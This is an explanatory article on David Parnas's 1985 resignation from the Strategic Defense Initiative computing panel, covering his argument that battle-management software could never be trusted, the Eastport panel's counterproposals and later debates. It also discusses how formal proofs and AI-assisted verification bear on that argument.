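# David Parnas's 1985 resignation from the "Star Wars" computing panel and his case that its software could not be trusted

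## Parnas, the panel and the resignation

On 28 June 1985 David Lorge Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American programme to develop a defence against nuclear ballistic missiles. He was a professor of computer science and a long-standing consultant to the US Navy. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and in them he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software such a defence would depend on. Newspapers in North America and Europe reported the story, and computer scientists debated over the following months whether he was right.

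President Ronald Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which most people knew as "Star Wars", in a March 1983 speech asking scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Charles Mohr reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) that by the summer of 1985 the SDI Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme, hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and testing, though design work had only just begun.

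### What the computers had to do

*Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report that the Eastport Study Group published after Parnas had left the panel, describes the flight of an intercontinental missile. The missile burns its engines for several minutes, and during this boost phase it is bright, fragile and easy to find. It then releases a carrier that sends about ten warheads, along with any decoys, onto slightly different paths. Warheads and decoys coast through space together for 20 to 30 minutes. The heavy warheads separate from the light decoys when they reach the atmosphere, but by then the defence may have as little as 40 seconds left. The basic plan was for at least three layers of sensors and weapons, one for each phase of the flight, with the boost-phase weapons in orbit.

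Software, usually called battle-management software, would have to run all of this. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) lists its jobs. It had to warn of an attack quickly and reliably, work out where the attack came from and its likely targets, and calculate each missile's path. It had to tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to particular sensors and weapons through all three phases, control each weapon in detail, and judge after every shot whether the target had been destroyed. These jobs depend on one another. If the software mistakes a decoy for a warhead, it wastes a shot, and if it mistakes a miss for a hit, it lets a warhead through.

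### A consultant to the Navy

Parnas was 44 when he resigned. He grew up in New York City, earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1965, and by 1985 was teaching at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. Programmers knew him best for information hiding, a design principle he set out in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). A large program is made of parts, called modules, that different people write. Parnas's rule was that each module should conceal one design decision that might change, so that changing it does not disrupt the other modules.

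He came to the idea during a year at the Dutch company Philips. According to Parnas (2002) in *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, a database programmer drew the layout of a block of data on a napkin for a colleague who was writing a compiler, the layout later changed but nobody updated the drawing, and the two products failed to work together. If the layout had been hidden inside the database module, the compiler team would have had nothing to copy. The Pentagon funded this research. The title page of the 1971 version of the paper has an acknowledgement to the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Department's office for long-range research.

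His work for the Navy began in the same year, when it asked him to review a new computer design. He found the design inept and joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington in a campaign against it. Contractors and civil servants had tied their careers to the machine, and it took several years to persuade senior officers that they were wasting money, as he recalled in an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987). According to Parnas's *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a consultant to the laboratory from 1972 and ran its software engineering research section half-time from 1979 to 1982. He was still working on one of its projects when the SDIO approached him.

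That project was a second version of the navigation and weapons-delivery software for the A-7E, a Navy fighter-bomber. The Navy wanted to see whether methods such as information hiding would work in a real military program. Parnas and his colleagues needed 523 pages just to state what the software had to do. So he had spent years on programs that must identify a target and release a weapon within a fixed time, and he regarded SDI as an extreme example of the same kind of system.

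Parnas was not the first to say that software would be SDI's weak point. The computer scientist Jon Jacky had published an article on it in *The Atlantic* that June, and he writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he believes it was the first in a popular magazine. Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was making a similar case in July. But officials could hardly attribute Parnas's doubts to pacifism or to ignorance of how the military writes programs. He held a secret clearance, sat on the SDIO's own panel and had no quarrel with weapons work in general, which he pointed out set him apart from many other academic critics. In December he told a Senate subcommittee that he was still doing other military work and had no political objection to SDI, Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. His was the first known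 resignation by a scientist whom the SDIO had hired, according to *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* in the *Los Angeles Times*.

According to *Speaking as scientists*, a study of the Star Wars debate, physicists discussed the defence as a simple system under physical laws, while computer professionals discussed it as a complex system and looked at how people produce such systems. Where a physicist could cite a law, Parnas had to rely largely on what happens when people build large programs, so readers who have never built one must decide whether to believe him.

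Parnas had no inside knowledge of an SDI design, because none existed, and he had attended only one meeting of the panel. His case could rest only on features that any defence of this kind would share. Other scientists told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had judged the concept too hastily, before anyone had fully developed it.

### From the invitation to the newspapers

In May 1985 the SDIO asked Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management at $1,000 a day, to recommend a programme of research that would solve the computing problems of a space-based defence (Parnas, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, 1988). In a German article, *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI", 1987), he wrote that the SDIO had presented the programme to him as a way out of the arms race.

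Newspapers disagreed about the size of the panel. Mohr counted nine scientists and the *Los Angeles Times* ten members. The Eastport Study Group's report lists eight members, including the chairman but not Parnas, so Mohr's figure is probably right, unless somebody else also left before the report appeared. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired the panel. The other members included computer scientists from Princeton, Caltech and Berkeley, two scientific officers from the Office of Naval Research and a retired Air Force general. Richard Lipton, the member from Princeton, had once been Parnas's doctoral student.

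Parnas went to the first meeting and then spent two weeks writing position papers on the problems that battle-management software would raise. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had concluded the panel would not solve them. On 28 June he sent his resignation, with 17 pages of memoranda, to Navy Commander James Offutt, the SDIO's deputy director for battle management, command, control and communications.

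In the letter, Parnas responded to Reagan's appeal to scientists. He wrote that they had a duty to tell the President and the public that they had "no technological magic" that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He thought most of the money would be wasted. He expected Offutt to find software experts who disagreed, because many of them saw SDI as a rich source of research funds and an enjoyable puzzle. A journalist who interviewed him in London that August, and later republished the article as *STAR WARS TO OUR WARS* (2007), quoted another line, in which Parnas said that he could not in good conscience accept further pay for "useless effort". He expected to lose all his military contracts at once because of the protest, and was surprised when he did not.

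Mohr's story appeared in the *New York Times* on 12 July with Offutt's answer. Offutt thought it "probably true" that current programming techniques would not give reliable results. But he said the SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to explore new methods, which was the whole point of SDI as a research programme. He added that the aim was realistic testing, which he was convinced computer simulation of possible events could provide.

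This reply concedes a good deal. It would also be fair if Parnas had claimed only that the methods of 1985 were too weak, because nobody starts a research programme with the results in hand. But he thought the main obstacle was that a nuclear attack could not be rehearsed and there would be no second attempt, and better ways of writing programs would not change that. Only Offutt's remark about simulation addresses this point, and it needs an argument that Mohr's story does not contain, because a simulation is built on somebody's assumptions about the attack and the attacker is free to do something else.

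Charles Seitz, the panel's member from Caltech, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was not convinced "that it's either feasible or infeasible". The panel met on 17 days that summer. On 13 August it invited Jim Horning, a software researcher, who described his visit in Peter Neumann's electronic digest, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985). Horning thought the members were neither fools nor charlatans. They accepted Parnas's judgement that present techniques could not produce the software as an earlier Pentagon study had conceived it, and they were asking whether changing the problem could make it soluble. Seitz and Richard Lau, one of the two Navy officers, both said they would not be satisfied with a recommendation that ignored the critics. In December the panel concluded that the software was within reach.

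### The essays and their argument

Parnas first issued the essays as a University of Victoria report. *American Scientist*, the journal of the research society Sigma Xi, published a revised version in its September–October 1985 issue to start a scientific discussion of whether the project was feasible. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, then printed *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* twice. It appeared in the specialist newsletter *Software Engineering Notes* in October and in *Communications of the ACM*, which had a much wider readership, in December. Dutch, Japanese, German, Hebrew and Swedish translations followed. Parnas had kept jargon out of the essays so that non-programmers could read them.

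In the first four essays, Parnas explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products, why the SDI software in particular would be untrustworthy, why the usual way of writing military programs is inadequate, and what research in software engineering can and cannot improve. In the next three, he explained why artificial intelligence would not help, why automatic programming (having a computer produce the program from a description of what is wanted) would not help either, and why program verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would not be enough. In the eighth, he explained why military funding of computing research is inefficient, in answer to people who thought SDI worth the money for the research alone, even if it never produced a defence.

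Parnas did not number his premises. Put in plain words, the argument that runs through the first seven essays has four:

1. The system must work the first time anyone uses it in earnest, because that first use will be a nuclear attack.
2. People come to have confidence in a large program by testing it under realistic conditions and by correcting the faults that appear in use.
3. SDI could have neither. A realistic test would require something close to a nuclear war, and a real attack would be over before programmers could repair anything.
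4. No other method, whether better engineering, artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proof, could supply the missing confidence.

If all four hold, even a team that had built the system would, in his words, "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

This conclusion is about evidence, and it leaves open the possibility that the software might work. But the headline on Mohr's story used the word "impossible", and Parnas himself was not always careful. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that he did not believe anybody was going to build the thing, and he introduced the essays as an explanation of why many computer scientists thought that such systems "cannot be built". Readers who attacked that stronger claim had some excuse. One of them was John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had named artificial intelligence. In August 1985 he complained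 on an electronic bulletin board that no accepted principle of computer science showed that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. Parnas replied that he had never said so. He described his position as "much weaker and safer", namely that nobody can know with confidence that the program meets its specification (the precise statement of what it must do) or that the specification is the right one.

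## Why the software could not be trusted: the argument and the replies

Parnas began with a difference between programs and the things other engineers build. The bending of a beam, for example, is a continuous function of the load, so within the beam's normal range, a slightly heavier load bends it only slightly more. An engineer can therefore test the beam at a few loads and trust the mathematics for the loads in between.

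Software that works in some cases can fail in similar ones. If a programmer reserves space for 999 targets, the program may work perfectly with 500 or 900 and collapse at 1,000. Testing every case is also impossible. A program with only 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states, and checking a billion of them every second would take some 40 trillion years. Computer circuits also have a great many states, but manufacturers build them from copies of a few small parts and can test each part completely. Programs have little of this repetition. Parnas thought that dividing a program into modules helped, because a programmer can analyse each one fully, but modules can still interact in unexpected ways.

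In his third essay he argued that the usual way of writing programs makes things worse. Programmers learn to "think like a computer", writing down the steps the machine must take, in order. Once the program branches and loops, they have to remember every route the machine could have taken to a given point and what each stored value means there, and eventually they make a mistake. When several computers run at once, programmers no longer have a single sequence to follow.

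People still rely on large programs, because users run into the faults and programmers remove them. In Parnas's military examples, programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to change the software, and they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He wrote that software becomes reliable "only through such modifications".

That "only" is too strong. The Eastport panel pointed out that the space shuttle had never encountered an error in the code that controls its ascent and descent, although less critical faults had delayed launches. Parnas addressed space missions in the interview republished as *STAR WARS TO OUR WARS*. Engineers on Apollo could predict how the moon would behave, he said, and "there were no decoy moons to confuse us". The shuttle had manual fallbacks and no surprise launches. So his case depends on conditions peculiar to SDI.

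### Six features of the SDI software

In the second essay Parnas listed six features of the battle-management software and drew a consequence from each.

1. **Unknown targets.** Nobody can know before the battle exactly how the enemy's warheads and decoys will behave. Programmers need this information to decide how to recognise a target, how often to measure its position and how to filter out noise. If they guess wrong, or the enemy changes something on the day, the software is likely to contain subtle but fatal errors.
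2. **Unpredictable equipment.** An attacker may destroy or jam some of the sensors, weapons and communication links. Parnas had seen programs cope with lost equipment only where the failures were rare, independent of one another and predictable from experience, and where the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm.
3. **No realistic test.** Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft requires ground tests and then flights that closely imitate battle, and faults still appear in combat. SDI would have no equivalent of those flights.
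4. **No time for repairs.** The war would last 30 to 90 minutes.
5. **Hard deadlines.** A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the warhead. Programmers usually guarantee deadlines by working out a schedule for the heaviest possible load, but here the enemy would decide the load and also how many computers were left to carry it.
6. **Changing components.** Each sensor and weapon would have its own large program, which its makers could modify independently, and new types would keep arriving after deployment. Every change risks upsetting the programs that depend on it.

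Other systems share some of these difficulties. In *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002), Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist who built a university course unit around the dispute, compares SDI with five of them. A chess program faces an intelligent opponent but has no sensor data to interpret. A nuclear power plant must respond in time, but no one designs its accidents to deceive it. In his comparison, only SDI has every difficulty, including an adversary who controls the starting conditions.

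Software can be trusted even if it contains errors. People trust telephone exchanges, for example, because long use has shown which of their errors matter. Parnas objected that SDI's software would also contain errors, but nobody would have found out which ones mattered.

Parnas also made a forecast, which is separate from his argument. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that. That period ended in 2005, and better programming tools could have proved him wrong at any time. His claim that we will "never" be able to trust the system has no time limit, because it rests on the impossibility of rehearsing a nuclear war.

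### What a run of successful tests can show

In *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software* (1990), Parnas and his colleagues John van Schouwen and Shu Po Kwan quantified how much testing can show about a program's reliability. A program that fails, on average, once in every 1,000 uses has a 0.999 probability of passing a single randomly chosen test, and a 0.999<sup>N</sup> probability of passing N independent tests in a row. It has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and that chance does not drop below 1% until about 4,600 tests.

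The calculation holds only if testers draw the tests at random from the situations the program will meet in service. For SDI, one "use" is an entire nuclear attack. Ruling out even a one-in-ten failure rate with the same 99% confidence would take 44 attacks, and only the Soviet general staff's plans would contain the right situations to draw from. Offutt's computer simulations could easily supply 4,600 attacks, but only of the kinds their programmers had imagined.

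Parnas's work on Darlington, a nuclear power station in Ontario, shows that he accepted that software could be trusted before an emergency, provided that it was small and somebody could say exactly what it had to do. Darlington's reactors have computer-controlled emergency shutdown systems, and Canada's nuclear regulator, with Parnas as a consultant, was reluctant to license them until it had better evidence about the software. The programs only had to read the instruments, compare the readings with set limits and shut down the reactor if necessary. One group of engineers wrote tables of what the software should do, another worked out from the code what it actually did, and a third compared the two. Physicists could also describe how a reactor behaves in an accident, so testers knew what situations to try. The regulator eventually allowed the plant to operate.

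### The Eastport reply

Although the Eastport Study Group reached a favourable conclusion, it accepted part of Parnas's case. The panel wrote that the software would inevitably contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war. It also rejected the contractors' designs because they required excessively sophisticated software and could not be tested adequately. But it thought the remedy was to redesign the defence so that the software had less to do and could tolerate the remaining errors.

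The contractors had followed an earlier Pentagon study and assumed that every part of the defence would share one picture of every object in the sky. The panel saw no need for this. A general does not direct each soldier, and a weapon in orbit has no immediate use for details of events beyond its range. The panel proposed loosely coordinated battle groups, each with several sensor and weapon platforms a few hundred kilometres apart. Within a group, the computers might exchange detailed measurements every hundredth of a second, but they would send only a summary to higher command, about once a second.

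Loose coordination wastes some shots, since two platforms may fire at the same missile. From a preliminary analysis and simulations of the boost phase, the panel estimated that platforms choosing targets using only their own sensors would need about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence to destroy the same number of missiles. The extra shots would be expensive, because weapons and sensors would account for nearly all the cost of the system. The panel answered that a design which saved hardware through cleverer software might be cheaper but "simply does not work".

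In return, the Pentagon could test one group thoroughly and infer how the rest would perform. The panel compared this with the American nuclear missile force, which nobody has tested as a whole either. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners assume that about 80% of those missiles would hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. Different companies could also write the software for different groups, so that one company's mistake would not appear in every group.

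This reply is strong because, if the groups are independent, it matters much less that nobody can rehearse a whole nuclear war. The panel also wanted to check rival simulators against one another, have teams of experts invent attacks, and run tests that fed simulated data to equipment already in orbit.

But this argument depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose there are 100 groups and each has an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, about 80 will work, and the chance that fewer than 65 do is under one in a thousand. If they all run the same program, and one attack in five includes a decoy that defeats it, the average is still 80, but in any one attack either all the groups work or none do. Twenty tests without that decoy would not reveal the problem. Missile failures are more independent because many of the faults, such as a bad weld or a leaking valve, affect only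 one missile.

Using software from several companies should help, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. Three programs that each fail once in 100 uses would all fail together only once in a million, if their failures were independent. In an experiment published in 1986, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people find the same things difficult. The Eastport panel had foreseen this problem and recommended research on it. Whichever programmers are chosen, their programs could also fail together if intelligence officers are wrong about Soviet decoys, because every company would rely on the same wrong information.

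Battle groups would not be fully independent. While warheads coasted through space, the groups would need to coordinate so that no single area on the ground faced too many at once. The panel thought this coordination could substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through. It conceded that the coordination software would be difficult to test directly and that testers would have to rely on simulations.

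### The public debates

Parnas and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum debated Seitz and Cohen of the Eastport panel at MIT in the autumn of 1985. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of SDI, sponsored the event. When the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, mentioned that planners wanted the system to keep a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, some of the audience laughed. Computers scattered across space and under attack would struggle to keep identical, up-to-date records.

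According to Bowyer in *Video Review*, Parnas said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". He wanted the kind of confidence a driver has that the car will start when the key turns, not perfection. He said his argument would hold whatever the size of the program. Seitz answered that the choice of design mattered much more than programming technique. He said that engineers understand hierarchies well, and that a chain of command suits the way the platforms are spread out in space and divides the software into parts that people can build and test separately. When Cohen offered the shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch until the last second, while a president cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

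Bowyer sums up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas. This is a fair account of the speeches, but it is harsh on the panel, because its written report proposed a way to test the system by inference from its parts.

Parnas addressed that idea at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins, a member of the group that had sponsored the MIT debate, wrote an account of the event for the electronic newsletter *Arms-Discussion Digest* (1985). Lipton, who had also served on the Eastport panel, went further than its report. He wanted separate platforms, each with its own sensors, weapons and computers, and no overall management system. Any coordination between platforms would be advisory. Different vendors could write the software, and he said one of them could even be the KGB.

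Parnas replied to Lipton that the platforms would still form a system. Telling warheads from decoys was so hard that the platforms would have to pool all their data, which would make them depend on one another again. He also attacked the assumption that the layers of the defence would fail independently, which he said was unproven and probably false. The debate's moderator put the Soviet arsenal at about 9,000 strategic warheads. If three independent layers each stopped 80% of what reached them, 72 warheads would get through, but that number would rise to 1,800 if one clever decoy defeated the second and third layers together.

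Lipton pointed to the banks, which form a huge system of independent parts that nobody has tested as a whole. Parnas replied with a story about a fraudulent cheque for $38,000 that carried one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The cheque went back and forth between the banks until the money was gone. Lipton said, correctly, that the banking system had not collapsed, and the case shows that a large system can survive its errors. But banks make payments every day, people eventually noticed the cheque, and the loss was small enough to learn from.

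How much failure is tolerable depends on what the defence is for. The Eastport panel did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect. It hoped they would make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, and an unreliable defence could do that, because the planners would not know when it would fail either. Herbert Lin objected to this emphasis on deterrence. Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied in *Star Wars Software* that it was not their job to propose national policy. Parnas thought an untrustworthy defence would give the United States the worst of both worlds. He said at Stanford that Americans would act as if it did not exist and go on relying on their own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to make its decisions on the assumption that it worked.

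### The 1988 assessment

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the software. Parnas and Seitz both sat on the study's advisory panel, although OTA alone was responsible for the findings. *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would suffer a catastrophic failure the first time it was used in a real war. OTA defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of 90% or more of the system's performance, and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary.

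OTA gave no numerical probability, and nobody had the data to calculate one. It reasoned from experience with large systems such as the long-distance telephone network, which had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Supporters of SDI often cited that network as proof that complex software could work, but engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories told Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first connected, even after rigorous tests. OTA doubted that the defence would pass even the more realistic tests possible in peacetime, and it did not expect software engineering to improve fast enough to make much difference.

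SDIO officials replied that the software problems would be manageable and adequate testing possible. They added that the military had deployed earlier systems without complete tests, including the Minuteman missile and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system. The Minuteman comparison repeats the Eastport analogy, which works only for parts that fail independently. Aegis is a better example of complex battle software, but its crews can test it against real targets at sea and programmers can correct the faults. The SDIO's own *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative. Final report* found a gap between the testing the defence would need and the technology likely to be available.

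### Missile defence since then

The United States never built SDI, so nobody has tested Parnas's conclusion directly, but later defences provide evidence about his premises. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer made a tiny rounding error each time it converted its clock reading. After about 100 hours of continuous use, the timing was off by a third of a second, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Designers had not expected a battery to run for so long. Patriot's software improved through use, as Parnas said software does, but the correction, which programmers had already written, did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

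Simulation and testing in the Pentagon also fell well short of what the Eastport panel had wanted. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed major military software in the early 1990s. The GAO reported in *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* that developers had tested programs against inaccurate models and left out tests of whole systems. An upgrade of the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre was eight years late and at least $600 million over budget, and it would do less than planned.

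The nearest thing to a national missile defence is a system of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which the United States began to install in 2004. It is meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests, most of which used one interceptor against one target. The system has never faced a real attack. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, said in 2001 that the country would probably deploy some defences before it finished testing them. Bowyer notes that Rumsfeld argued that even a defence that did not work properly would make an enemy hesitate.

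Israeli and American forces stopped most of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April and October 2024 and in June 2025, although some got through each time. These results show that computers can manage a missile battle. But the missiles carried conventional explosives, so Israel could survive a miss, and engineers could study each attack before the next one. Parnas said SDI would lack both of these conditions. The success of this limited defence therefore does not refute his claim that the software for a nearly perfect shield against thousands of nuclear warheads could not be trusted.

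The Golden Dome programme revives much of the original demand. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China. The order called for interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the boost phase. That May, Trump said the system would be close to 100% effective and would finish the job Reagan had started. The plan for large numbers of orbiting interceptors resembles the Eastport proposal more than the designs the panel rejected, and cheap satellites make it far more practical than it was in 1985. Engineers can test each type of interceptor against a real missile, but as of late 2026 there is no finished system, and nobody has found a way to rehearse a full Russian attack. Trump's order also commits the United States to keeping a secure second-strike capability, so the country would still rely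 on the threat of retaliation, as Parnas predicted it would if it could not trust its defence.

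## Whether better methods, AI or proof could replace testing

If nobody can rehearse a nuclear attack, confidence in the software has to come from something other than realistic testing. Parnas considered better software engineering, automatic programming, mathematical proof and artificial intelligence, and his fourth premise is that none of them would be enough. Later progress could weaken this premise more than the other three, because it depends partly on what programmers and computers could do in 1985.

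### Better engineering

By the late 1970s academics broadly agreed on how people should write large programs, but most working programmers ignored their advice. Practitioners doubted that programs written this way could run fast enough on real equipment. The Navy began Parnas's A-7 project in 1977 to close this gap between academic advice and working practice. It expected the project to take two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985.

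Parnas reported in his fourth essay that his team had shown people could write complete requirements for a military aircraft's program, divide it into modules and specify each module precisely before writing any code. They had not yet shown that these methods produced reliable code that fitted the aircraft's computer and ran fast enough to meet its deadlines. The methods reduced errors and the need for testing, but eliminated neither.

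He also found that the methods worked best for people who had built something similar before. Engineers often cannot decide what a new system should do until they have a version to try. Information hiding requires a designer to know which decisions might change, and in an unfamiliar system the designer will overlook some. For example, the team struggled to design a module that would hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had done it before. Nobody had built SDI's battle-management software before either. Parnas expected little help from new programming languages and tools, since a lack of them had not held his project back.

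One unfinished project is weak evidence for a general limit on software engineering. Missile-defence programs have also now been used in battle, so engineers have some of the experience that Parnas said was missing and would start from a much better position today. But those battles were against conventional missiles, and engineers can learn little from them about the decoys in a large nuclear attack.

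### Automatic programming

Throughout his career Parnas had heard that computers would soon write their own programs. The oldest paper he knew on the subject was Saul Gorn's, written in the 1940s at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army site. Programmers at the time punched holes in paper tape by hand, and Gorn's "automatic programming" meant typing a short code such as CLA and letting the machine punch the holes. Later the phrase meant writing in a language such as FORTRAN and letting the computer translate it. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

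Each new programming language had made programs more reliable, because programmers had fewer details to handle, but Parnas did not expect another large gain. Describing the steps the computer must take is already programming. If a description states only the desired result, he expected the computer to turn it into a program too inefficient for a system with limited computing power and strict deadlines.

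AI has made much of this forecast out of date. Language models now write much working software from ordinary English descriptions that contain no algorithm. Somebody must still say what the program should do. In *AI for software engineering*, the language designer Bertrand Meyer (2025) argues that this is among the hardest parts of the job. He points out that people can give rough requirements because human programmers fill the gaps with common sense.

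Today's models can fill some gaps too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways to use language models to find "logic bugs", in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because the program usually keeps running. To find one, a model has to infer what the developers intended.

SDI's gaps were different because programmers could not have worked out how Soviet decoys would behave from common sense or by studying the code. A model could guess, as an intelligence officer could, but nobody could check the guess before the attack.

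Meyer also worries that AI produces code that is only probably correct. Small chances of error add up across modules, so a system of 1,000 modules, each independently 99.9% likely to be correct, probably contains a mistake. But this is equally true of code written by people, and many errors do little harm. Meyer proposes having AI help write a precise specification alongside the program, then using a proof tool to check that the two agree.

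### Proof

A proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows, while a test shows only that it works on one input. Trying to prove the program correct would expose a failure at 1,000 targets even if no tester had thought to try that number. If such a proof could cover everything that matters in a missile defence, nobody would need to test the system under realistic battle conditions.

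Parnas had several objections to relying on proof. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that did well-defined mathematical tasks. A proof about SDI software would be enormous, and he did not trust long proofs that only their author had read, since even mathematicians publish proofs with errors. The available techniques did not work well for computers that share memory. In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would survive a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions. Above all, SDI had no specification to prove anything against, and if somebody wrote one, it might be wrong.

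John McCarthy thought this far too pessimistic. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), draft notes from that July, he wrote that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. He proposed testing the software in simulated environments more demanding than the real one and having computers check proofs about parts of it. As an example of success, he cited AT&T's telephone switching program, which he said had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. In a second draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he suggested that his colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their expertise to help the campaign against SDI.

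McCarthy was right that there is no such law. His telephone example is weaker, given what AT&T's engineers later told Congress about new equipment. His method also does not answer Parnas's main objection. McCarthy noted that the simulated environment would have to be written as a program so that a proof could refer to it. Such a proof would show only that the defence beats the simulated enemy. He wanted the software to adapt to uncertainty about Soviet weapons, but somebody would still have to state how far those weapons might differ from the simulation.

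The objection about size is much weaker now. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a 2005 program that translates C into machine code, among the first large successes. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the central part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. In *Communications of the ACM* (2018), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described how verified software protects an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, from cyberattacks in flight.

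AI then greatly reduced the work of producing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The team began with existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI"), published by the Russian software news site OpenNET (2026), the researchers automatically converted each test into a specification, and Claude then proved that no input up to a set size could make the program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that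 years of fuzz testing had missed.

Google researchers did something similar for the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that the code has important security properties, such as keeping old messages secret if an attacker later steals a key.

No one will read proofs of this length, but that matters less than Parnas supposed. A proof checker, a fairly small program, examines every step and rejects any that does not follow. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker catches their mistakes and they have to try again. The same approach works in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in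 11 days.

### What a proof can be about

In each of these software projects, people could already say what correct behaviour was. For the fuzz tests, the requirement was simply that the program should not crash. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published standard. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and a mathematical description of the processor. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

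Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work moves to specifications and models. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. CompCert and seL4 both had bugs despite their proofs.

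This distinction suggests that proof could now cover the requirements of a missile defence that do not depend on the enemy. For example, the tracking program should never crash, whatever its sensors report, and a weapon should never fire without authorisation. Parnas wrote that a convincing proof of "even a small portion" of the SDI software was inconceivable to him, but engineers could probably prove properties like these today.

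Other requirements depend on the enemy. "Shoot at warheads and ignore decoys" is useless as a specification until somebody describes both in terms of what the sensors will measure. If the description is wrong, the software can satisfy it and still shoot at decoys. A specification can also be wrong about ordinary conditions of use. A proof that assumed the Patriot would run only as long as its designers expected would not have revealed the fault at Dhahran.

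The recent proofs also do not answer some of Parnas's narrower objections. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The test programs do one thing at a time, whereas a battle network has many computers working at once, some of which an attacker may have destroyed.

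### Artificial intelligence

Parnas began his fifth essay by separating two meanings of "artificial intelligence". AI-1 was his term for using computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. What counts as AI-1 changes over time. People in the Middle Ages thought that arithmetic required intelligence, and now a calculator does it. AI-2 was a particular technique, heuristic or rule-based programming, in which researchers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write a program that follows them. A speech recogniser based on probability theory would be AI-1 but not AI-2.

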